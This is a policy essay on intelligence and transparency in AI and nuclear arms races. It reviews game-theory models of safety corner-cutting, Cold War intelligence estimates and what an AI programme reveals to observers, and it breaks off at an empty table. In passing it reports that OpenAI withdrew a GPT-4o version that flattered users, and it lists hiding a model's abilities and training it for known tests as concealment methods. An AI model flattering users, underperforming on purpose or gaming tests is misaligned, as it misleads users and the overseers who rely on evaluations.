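The higher score always wins in that model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended it to two states competing for a powerful military technology. State 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)],

where k is a state's performance, x − s, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher, it wins 55% of the time when m is 2, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. The payoffs are the same as before, so state 1 chooses its safety to maximise

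s₁ × Pr(1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × Pr(2 wins).

Let F be the cumulative distribution of capability after an adjustment for luck. When neither state knows any capability, both choose s = μ / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)]). When each knows its own, a state with capability x chooses

s(x) = ∫ F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η, integrating over c up to x.

Again, s cannot exceed 1. When capabilities are public, there is always exactly one equilibrium. It has no simple formula, so Emery-Xu and colleagues computed it numerically. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the earlier model.

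They proved that greater decisiveness always raises the risk in the two conditions with formulas, unless the risk is zero, and that learning their own capability never makes states safer. Learning each other's capability can make them safer, depending on m. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public capabilities were safer than private ones when m was below about 6, and riskier when it was above. The harm from disclosure is limited even in this hostile race. In the extreme case where luck plays no part, the earlier formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public.

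Luck affects states' behaviour most when they know they are closely matched. If luck plays little part in the race, either of two level states can win by cutting safety slightly more than the other. If luck matters a lot, the same cut barely improves a state's odds, so both become much more careful. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability has to plan for an average gap, which is fairly wide, so luck affects its choice less.

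Disclosing progress should lower the average risk early in a technology's development, when nobody can tell which approach will work. It should raise the risk near the end of the race if the rivals are hostile and have made similar progress.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the change with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily on the project because it mistakenly feared a German bomb, and it went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

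Emery-Xu and colleagues' other cases are less convincing. They contrast the space race, in which the public launch of Sputnik pushed the United States to revive a delayed satellite project, with South Africa's nuclear programme, which produced six weapons in secret without setting off a race. But the space race is clearer evidence of a government hurrying than of one cutting safety, and they concede that it was probably less dangerous than many other technology races. With only one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, many other differences between the programmes could explain the outcomes.

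Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from how soon and how confidently the competitors expect success. In 2023 they dismissed imminent human-level AI as hype because experts thought it was decades away. Expert timelines have since shortened, so by Emery-Xu and colleagues' own test the race now looks more decisive, and disclosure between close rivals looks more dangerous.

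Their basic model also omits the harm that the loser's AI systems can cause. They found that spreading responsibility for safety across both competitors makes each less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If the two share responsibility equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities choose barely half as much safety as in the basic model.

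### Knowing whether the rival has accelerated

A government may care more about whether its rival has decided to hurry than about the rival's capability. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models that choice as a simpler game. Two countries each choose a baseline programme or an accelerated one that pays less attention to risk, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The winner gets A and the other country gets B. At equal speeds each has a 50% chance of winning, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, z. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents shared dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

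Accelerating improves a country's prospects in the race by (0.5 − z)(A − B), whatever the rival does. If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If it is less than c, two outcomes are stable: both keep to the baseline or both accelerate.

With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for z, the gain from accelerating is 16. If c is 10, each country accelerates even when it is certain that its rival has not, so perfect intelligence would make no difference. If c is 30, a country should keep to the baseline when it is at least 53% sure that its rival is doing the same, and accelerate otherwise, so good intelligence could determine the outcome.

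Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments have the same information, agree on the benefits and risks, and are unaware only of each other's choice. Their hopes for cooperation depend heavily on this shared assessment. If one government puts c at 10 and the other at 30, the less worried government will accelerate, and the more worried one will have to follow once it knows. The more worried government's spies could describe the rival's models and data centres perfectly and still miss how dangerous the rival's leaders think AGI is, which is the decisive fact. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such differences in perception.

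They also studied a version with repeated rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries meanwhile benefit from lesser advances. Both could agree to keep to the baseline and to accelerate permanently if either broke the agreement. This can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and if restraint brings greater benefits in the meantime than mutual acceleration. Each country must also be able to detect the other's cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues want ways to verify commitments. Such an agreement would be hardest to keep when both governments thought AGI was close.

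Root's models of the race between the United States and China start from a harsher dilemma. In the single-round game, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but sabotage is each country's best policy whatever the other does, so neither benefits from knowing the other's choice, as in the example where c is 10. A real government would still have to find its rival's programme before sabotaging it, so poor intelligence might restrain it a little. Root then added "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each made the competition less stable.

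Cooperation was possible in Root's final model only because of the shared risks. In practice, each government would presumably have to take those risks seriously and believe that the other did too. In the models of Root and of Abraham and colleagues, knowing what a rival fears is therefore at least as useful as knowing about its technology.

### Finding out late

Even a government that detects every acceleration may detect it too late. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied how such delays affect two profit-seeking firms, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They were responding to a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up.

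In their model, each firm can change its speed of development at any time, from a pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety research advances at a constant lower speed, g. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research does.

Each firm sees the other's new models only when they are deployed, after a lag of L. A firm that secretly goes to full speed therefore builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices and starts racing too, and it keeps that lead until a disaster occurs. A longer lag makes secretly speeding up more tempting.

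An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the lag matters. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed and that the firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

| Yearly rate of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which the firms can keep pacing |
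|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, since both firms race |
| 5.5% | About 5 months |
| 7.5% | About 2 years and 8 months |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Transparency matters when firms consider the danger moderate, because a few months' difference in how soon they learn of each other's progress can then decide whether a truce holds. It does not help firms that consider the danger small, and those that consider it very large can keep a truce without it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could learn of each other's progress sooner by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, track their internal work.

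Transparency looks better in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues because the competitors can respond to what they learn. In the latter, a state discovers its rival's position and makes one irrevocable choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so each has a reason to behave well while it is watched.

Partial improvements in transparency can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In the model, each firm may also suspect that its rival is reckless and will never stop. When this suspicion is moderate, faster news can at first make an early stop impossible, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping early becomes possible again only when news travels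 faster still. The reason differs from the one in Debs and Monteiro's model, where middling detection led the target to arm more often, but in both models competitors exploit partly improved information.

### Kreps against Brundage

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for moving quickly to AGI and Miles Brundage warns against it. Kreps starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's "security dilemma", in which states that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assume the worst and respond in kind. A longer period of uncertainty before AGI creates more chances for such mistakes, as the Soviet-American crises between 1945 and 1962 did. She thinks fast development would be safer if rivals could track it. AGI itself might then help governments simulate how an opponent would interpret a sanction or a blockade.

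Kreps's argument assumes "a moderate level of transparency". Governments and competing companies would see benchmark results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, while the designs and training data could stay secret. Kreps admits that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that does not. She also admits that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

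Brundage thinks competition is already making companies less careful. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but outside testers were now getting a few days to a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known or easily found faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate a conflict before people can stop it.

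These companies already have roughly the transparency that Kreps assumes. They can test one another's released models and compare benchmark scores, but by Brundage's account they still cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues would predict this for close rivals in a decisive race. It is weak evidence against openness, because the companies might have cut as many corners, or more, if they had known less about each other.

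Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, disclosure helps most when progress is uncertain and success still looks distant, which fairly describes the long ambiguous period that worries her. If development speeds up and success looks near, the same disclosure may show two hostile governments that they are almost level and push both to cut safety. Fast and open development is one of the riskier combinations if the rivals are close. Openness without acceleration would resolve much of the ambiguity with less risk.

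Brundage's remedies also need openness. He wants common safety and security standards, audits that verify compliance, and incentives for companies and countries to take part. An audit could show whether a rival is skipping precautions or has secretly sped up, whereas a benchmark score shows only how capable it is. Abraham and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh, give good reasons to think that the kind of knowledge an audit provides can sustain restraint, at least between competitors who already fear the risks. Brundage notes that work on such verification is progressing more slowly than AI.

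None of this fully answers Kreps, who is mainly worried about war, because the models of corner-cutting do not include attacks. A government has less reason to bomb a rival if it learns that the rival has no secret programme, but it may skip a month of testing if it learns that the rival is a month behind.

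## Nuclear intelligence from 1945 to today

American knowledge of Soviet nuclear forces was poor in the 1940s and 1950s and became good in the 1960s. Knowledge of Russian forces today is still good but declining, because the United States has lost some of its sources since 2020. Historians can check many of the old American estimates against Soviet archives and interviews, but they know much less about what Soviet intelligence believed about the United States.

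The first large error was overestimating Germany's progress towards a bomb. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, feared that Germany was ahead, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The German army gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, and German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The Americans learned most of this only in late 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Strasbourg and found a German physicist's papers. By then the United States had built huge factories to make the bomb's fuel, and it continued the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because there was no German bomb to deter, but almost no one else did.

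### The first Soviet bomb

The next error was a failure to warn of the first Soviet atomic test. In October 1946 the American office responsible for national intelligence estimates predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts thought that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) observes that further analysis had made the prediction more precise but less accurate. The office repeated the 1948 estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. According to Burr (2009), analysts repeated it again on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

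The analysts had relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. But a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the factory was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month, while the entire United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use in those quantities except to make uranium metal, and the shipments could have supported the production of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that this was impossible because it exceeded their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. They raised that estimate in 1948 and, according to the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, increased the number of bombs they expected as a result. But they kept mid-1953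 as the most probable date of the first one.

The United States discovered the Soviet nuclear test through radioactive debris. The Air Force had a basic detection network running by spring 1949. On 3 September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected particles that set off the network's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, but these false alarms were tolerable because an alert led only to further analysis. Laboratories then analysed more air samples, the Navy tested rainwater, and British aircraft made their own flights. Within three weeks, scientists knew that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in late August.

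Stalin had wanted to keep the bomb secret so that the United States would not speed up its own programme. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. The test helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for a massive increase in military spending.

American analysts then made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviet threat. Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, recounts in his history *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that in August 1950 the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs, although the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons. That December, during the Korean War, the agencies warned that Moscow might already have decided on a general war. Garthoff found that the agencies had no concrete intelligence about Soviet intentions and were following the alarm of American politicians.

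### The bomber and missile gaps

Through the 1950s and 1960s the agencies issued joint forecasts called National Intelligence Estimates. The table uses Garthoff's figures to compare some of them with the forces the Soviet Union actually built. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) could reach the United States from Soviet territory, while medium- and intermediate-range missiles threatened Europe and Asia.

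| Soviet forces | American forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, forecast in 1955–57 | 700–800 | At most 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Medium bombers by 1958, forecast in 1954–57 | About 700 | More than 1,400 by 1960 |
| ICBM launchers by mid-1961, forecast in December 1957 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers by mid-1961, forecast in 1960 | 250, then no growth | 709 by mid-1964 |
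| ICBM launchers by mid-1970, forecast in 1964 | 400–700 | 1,371 |

The "bomber gap" began with an air display in 1955. The Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stand several times in different formations. American analysts concluded that there were at least 20 flying and perhaps 40 in all, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. They also expected the Soviet Union to follow the United States in mass-producing a long-range jet bomber. In response, the United States sped up production of its B-52 bombers, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

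In July 1956 the CIA's new U-2 spy plane, which flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers, but according to an account on the C&E Museum's *Metz, France* page, the photographs showed none. The agencies lowered their forecasts over the next two years as they studied the aircraft factories. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* reports that the 1957 forecast for 1960 was 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers, and that a year later it was 100–200. But the agencies now also thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1962 or even 1961, which raised the prospect of a missile gap.

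Until 1957, US intelligence agencies predicted that the first Soviet ICBMs would be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October, the agencies moved the date earlier and raised their estimates of how many missiles it would have. When Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959, Air Force intelligence thought that the missile was working well and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought that the missile had unsolved problems.

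In an earlier *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department, U.S. intelligence agencies expected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. They cut the figure to between 10 and 25 in September 1961, after satellites had photographed many of the suspected sites. Air Force intelligence dissented in the revised *National Intelligence Estimate*, also published by the State Department, because it still believed that there had been about 50 in the middle of the year. A later estimate in the State Department records confirmed that the true number was four, all at one site. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their bulky first missiles and wait for a better one.

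The "missile gap" became a major issue in the 1960 presidential election, which John F. Kennedy won after promising to close it. In its internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA accepted that its estimates had contributed to the alarm but denied that they had caused it, blaming the shock of Soviet missile and space successes instead. That defence is partly fair, because Sputnik would have frightened politicians and newspapers without any secret forecasts, but a forecast of 500 missiles probably added to their fear.

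### Satellites and treaties

Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended U-2 flights over the country, but American satellites began returning photographs that August. Analysts studied the launch sites at Soviet test ranges, then searched for similar ones elsewhere. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory most likely to hold ICBMs. They had ruled out many suspected locations and had evidence of five ICBM sites, two of them in places they had not suspected. They also confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe.

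From then on, the agencies' counts of existing missiles were mostly accurate, but their forecasts were still poor. Satellites could photograph silos under construction but could not show how many more Soviet leaders planned to build. Until the late 1960s, the agencies predicted far too few ICBMs because they assumed Soviet leaders would settle for the few hundred missiles needed to deter an attack. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, since the United States also wanted to deter attack and was building more than 1,000.

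The two countries protected this kind of collection in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, known as SALT I. Each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, and not to use deliberate concealment that would impede them. Neither had to admit the other's inspectors. Satellites could count launchers but not warheads, and the interim agreement limited only launchers. Both countries kept to the agreement but shifted their competition to warheads, putting several on each missile, each able to strike a different target. By 1980 the United States had about 9,200 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 6,000.

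Inspections helped to fill that gap. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases and watch the gate of a missile factory around the clock. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) added detailed exchanges of data and more kinds of inspection. Its successor, New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. Inspectors could choose a missile, look at its covered front section and check that it carried the declared number of warheads. They saw only a sample, but a government that lied in its declarations risked being caught because it could not be sure which missile they would choose.

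### The dispute over Soviet intentions

In 1976, when American satellite coverage was good, members of a presidential advisory board complained that intelligence estimates were too complacent about Soviet aims. George Bush, then director of the CIA, let a panel of outside experts known as Team B examine the same secret data and write a rival assessment. Extracts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) show that the panel's main complaint was that the CIA treated deterrence and preparations to fight a nuclear war as alternatives. Team B thought the Soviet Union was pursuing both and might seriously believe it could win such a war.

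Much of Team B's case depended on the purpose of a visible build-up. The Soviet Union was replacing its older ICBMs with larger ones that carried several warheads, and American intelligence agencies knew well how many there were. But *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) shows from Soviet archives that the agencies overestimated the new missiles' accuracy, which determined whether they could destroy American missiles in hardened silos. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius within which half the warheads land. Before Team B, the official estimate for the first of the new missiles was about 470 metres. Afterwards the agencies generally assumed 400, but the real figure was 650 to 700. For the improved versions that the Soviet Union began testing in 1977, the Americans estimated 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners used 350 to 400.

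In 1978, American intelligence projected that within ten years a Soviet attack could leave no more than about 17 of 1,000 American silo-based missiles intact. Fear of this "window of vulnerability" helped justify the MX missile, the Trident II submarine missile and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force only barely reached the capability that the Americans had attributed to it a decade earlier.

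Garthoff judges that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also treated the lack of intelligence on a new Soviet method of tracking submarines as ominous, and no such method appeared. Better collection cannot reassure anyone who treats missing evidence as a sign of danger. A Senate committee's review, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, was more favorable about some of the panel's technical points but found that the group studying Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. After Team B, the CIA, the State Department and the armed services continued to attach conflicting interpretations of Soviet aims to the same estimates.

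Later evidence suggests that Team B was half right about Soviet plans but wrong about the beliefs behind them. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a Pentagon contractor's study based on interviews with senior Soviet officials. They confirmed that the Soviet Union had sought more ICBMs than the United States and had planned to fight a nuclear war if one came, but said that its leaders expected such a war to be catastrophic. In 1968 a Soviet defence ministry study had found that the country could not win even if it struck first. The interviewees had reasons to present their old policies as defensive and may have misremembered events, but Podvig's documents support them on an important point. After a fierce internal debate, Soviet leaders chose to put their new missiles in hardened silos,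 which a state that intended to strike first would need much less.

Soviet analysts made a similar mistake about the United States. Their satellites showed that American silos stood close together and had little protection overhead, so they concluded that the missiles inside were for a first strike. Each country could see the other's missiles clearly but misjudged their purpose.

### After New START

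On-site inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, mainly because of American support for Ukraine. It stopped sending data, notifications and missile-test measurements, and the United States responded in kind.

After that, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials still found that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, one of which was 1,550 deployed warheads. But in their report for 2024 they wrote that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of the year. National technical means could rule out a large violation but could not settle whether there had been a small one.

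In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but apparently gave no formal reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that he called that day for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. It found no active negotiations on new limits that month, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that both countries had agreed to keep talking.

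The lost information matters more now that the limits are gone, because either side could quickly put more warheads on its existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could raise its ICBM force from 400 warheads to as many as 800, and could realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 on submarines. Satellites would probably detect a programme of new silos long before it was complete, but they might miss much of an increase in warheads on existing missiles, because a missile with one warhead looks much like a missile with three from above.

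States may be able to recover some of the loss without inspectors. A researcher at the Federation has proposed "cooperative technical means", in which states would agree to use government or commercial satellites to monitor one another's missile launchers and bombers. This would help most with counting launchers and bombers, which governments can already do fairly well on their own.

China has never accepted inspections or limits on its nuclear forces, so the United States has had no comparable access to lose. Outsiders can still see much of its build-up. In 2021 private researchers using commercial satellite images found three new fields with around 300 missile silos in total. It was much harder to tell how many of the silos would hold missiles, and how many warheads China was making. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had just over 200 warheads and would at least double that number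 within ten years. By 2024 it put the number at more than 600. The faster growth surprised US analysts partly because they had not foreseen China's decisions, much as they had not foreseen the Soviet decisions behind the ICBM build-up of the late 1960s.

Talks that might explain those decisions have also lapsed. China suspended discussions on strategic stability in 2024 in response to American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. Trump spoke to President Xi Jinping as New START was about to expire, but neither government's summary of the call mentioned nuclear arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

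### Worst-case planning

The Federation of American Scientists expects both Russia and the United States to rely more on worst-case assumptions now that they know less about each other. The strongest historical support for this is a 1967 speech by Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968. In the speech, which Weapons and Warfare also recounts, he explained that the United States had built so many missiles because it was uncertain about Soviet intentions and had to insure itself against a large Soviet build-up.

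This is revealing testimony from the person who planned the force, but it doesn't show that a lack of intelligence about existing missiles caused the build-up. Satellites had disproved the missile gap in McNamara's first year in office, and the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. McNamara was uncertain about the Soviet Union's future plans, which Soviet leaders may not have settled yet. He also faced pressure from an Air Force that wanted many more missiles than he approved.

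The forecasts in the table are also hard to explain by worst-case thinking alone. Working with poor information, analysts predicted too many heavy bombers but too few medium ones, and far too few missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. Garthoff attributes much of this to their assumption that Soviet planners shared American priorities and cared most about striking the other superpower. For Moscow, the American and allied forces in nearby countries were at least as urgent a concern.

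Their employers' interests also affected analysts' estimates. During the missile gap, Army and Navy intelligence consistently made lower and more accurate forecasts than the Air Force, which ran the American bomber and ICBM forces and would gain most from a larger Soviet threat. Garthoff adds that many analysts considered high estimates prudent, because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would only waste money. They rarely considered that the American response to an overestimate might lead the Soviet Union to build more weapons.

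The evidence that the loss of information since 2023 has led to worst-case planning is weak. That year, some members of Congress called the extension of New START naive, and a congressional commission recommended options for a larger arsenal. But a major reason for the commission's advice was the growth of China's forces, which it could see. The Biden administration's 2024 guidance on nuclear weapons did not order an increase, even though Russia had by then stopped sharing data. American officials also described Russia's possible violation cautiously and did not assume the worst. Three years is a short period to judge from, however, and the treaty's limits applied throughout. Any later build-up would be hard to attribute to the loss of information alone, because the hostility that ended the inspections also gives each country other reasons to arm.

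### What kept the Cold War stable

By the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union knew a great deal about each other's forces, which may help explain why they never fought a nuclear war. Both had also acquired second-strike capability by then, which may be the better explanation. The two explanations are easiest to separate in periods when a country had either that knowledge or second-strike capability, but not both.

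Knowledge alone did not bring stability. In late 1961 the United States had good intelligence and much stronger nuclear forces than the Soviet Union, whose ability to retaliate was doubtful. That October an American official publicly revealed how far behind the Soviet Union was, and a year later the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to war. In December 1960 Air Force intelligence had warned that Soviet leaders might exploit their supposed missile advantage within 24 months. Garthoff points out that the crisis came within that period but grew out of Soviet weakness.

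Intelligence collection did help during the Cuban missile crisis. American agencies had predicted that the Soviet Union probably would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but U-2 photographs revealed them before all of them were ready. This gave Kennedy several days to consider his options in private and choose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike. With poorer collection, he might have learned of the missiles only when they were ready to fire.

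The interviews with Soviet officials provide more direct evidence that secure forces matter. In the 1960s, Soviet commanders wanted the ability to strike preemptively because they feared an American surprise attack and thought they could barely retaliate after one. Their political leaders later insisted on hardened silos and better warning systems so that the Soviet Union could retaliate. According to the interviewees, Brezhnev renounced preemption in 1980. Soviet satellites had meanwhile provided a good view of the American silos, which reinforced fears of a first strike. More survivable forces seem to have weakened the case for striking first, even though better imagery had not removed the fear.

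American fears in the late 1970s fit the same pattern. Even if a Soviet attack had destroyed most of the ICBMs in their silos, the United States would still have had its submarines and bombers. Podvig notes that these could have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet Union's economic value. The mistaken estimates of Soviet missile accuracy contributed to an expensive arms build-up, but they gave neither side a good reason to attack.

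For second-strike capability to deter, a leader has to believe that the rival could retaliate, but that belief requires much less detailed knowledge than an arms treaty does. Soviet leaders did not need to know how many warheads each American submarine carried to understand that a few surviving submarines could destroy their cities. Garthoff reports that American agencies regularly agreed, without dissent, that the Soviet Union lacked the forces to be confident of surviving and winning a nuclear war, though they argued about whether its leaders hoped to acquire such forces.

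Secure forces therefore probably did more than good intelligence to prevent a first strike, although intelligence did more to restrain the arms race by disproving the bomber gap and making the 1972 limits possible. The case for secure forces rests on one rivalry and on officials' recollections after it ended, so it is far from proof. But if it is right, a state can misjudge its rival badly and still have little reason to attack, provided both can retaliate. It also means that collection good enough to locate every launcher and submarine could make a crisis more dangerous.

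## What can be observed of an AI programme and what stays hidden

American satellites could count Soviet missiles but not the warheads on them, and AI programmes pose the same problem on a larger scale. The table lists nine things an intelligence service could try to observe. Its ratings are approximate because a well-placed agent or a successful intrusion could improve any of them.

| Observable | Main ways to collect on it | Reliability | How to hide or fake it |
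|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales figures, customs records, supply-chain reports, agents | Good for a country's total, poor for a single site | Smuggling, front companies |
| Data centres | Satellite imagery, planning notices | Good for size, fair for computing power | Renting abroad, spreading servers among ordinary buildings, decoy cooling equipment |
| Electricity | Images of substations and cooling, heat sensors, utility records | Good for capacity, fair for actual use | On-site generators, pointless work to simulate activity |
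| Staff | Job advertisements, author lists, agents | Fair for numbers and skills, poor for current projects | Ending publication, misleading job titles |
| Money | Company accounts, budgets, purchasing notices | Good for listed companies, poor for private ones and secret state funds | Subsidiaries, vague budget lines |
| Algorithms | Research papers, agents, computer intrusion | Poor without a leak or theft | Secrecy, planted results |
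| Training data | Purchases, contractors, agents, computer intrusion | Poor | Secrecy, buying through intermediaries |
| Released models | Direct testing | Good for a minimum level of ability | Withholding abilities, training for known tests |
| Internal models | Agents, computer intrusion, company statements, outside auditors | Poor | Silence, exaggerated leaks |

Chips are hard to hide in bulk because so few companies can make advanced ones. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it produces, and found that Huawei's total output of computing power was roughly 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI, the research group that published their work, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

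But national production figures do not show who is using the chips. Chinese companies also rent computing power from foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts the amount at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A photograph of one of these data centres would not identify the tenant. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a customer-identity check.

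Spending is easiest to observe at companies that publish accounts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. ByteDance, the largest Chinese spender, is private and rents nearly all its data-centre space. Everlyn and colleagues still estimate that it occupies about a fifth of China's capacity, using a building-by-building database that they sell. They also report that published estimates of China's total capacity differ 15-fold.

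Silence from a rival's researchers can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence in AI, where companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

People with inside access can reveal much more. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and training methods, and Huawei's hardware. Even a genuine transcript shows only what the speaker believed or wanted the audience to believe. The paper also considers whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips,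 as it claims.

### From a photograph to a training run

Suppose an analyst finds a data centre with enough cooling for 100 megawatts of servers. If it is full of H100 chips, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the other equipment, it holds about 71,000 of them. During training, each chip might carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 40% of its theoretical peak at the usual precision. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

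71,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government if they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The analyst cannot see which chips are at the site or how efficiently the operator uses them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100s each. The table applies these ratings to the same site, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per Huawei chip and 2 kilowatts per B200 or B300.

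| Chips at a 100-megawatt site | Number of chips | Operations in 90 days at 20% of peak | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
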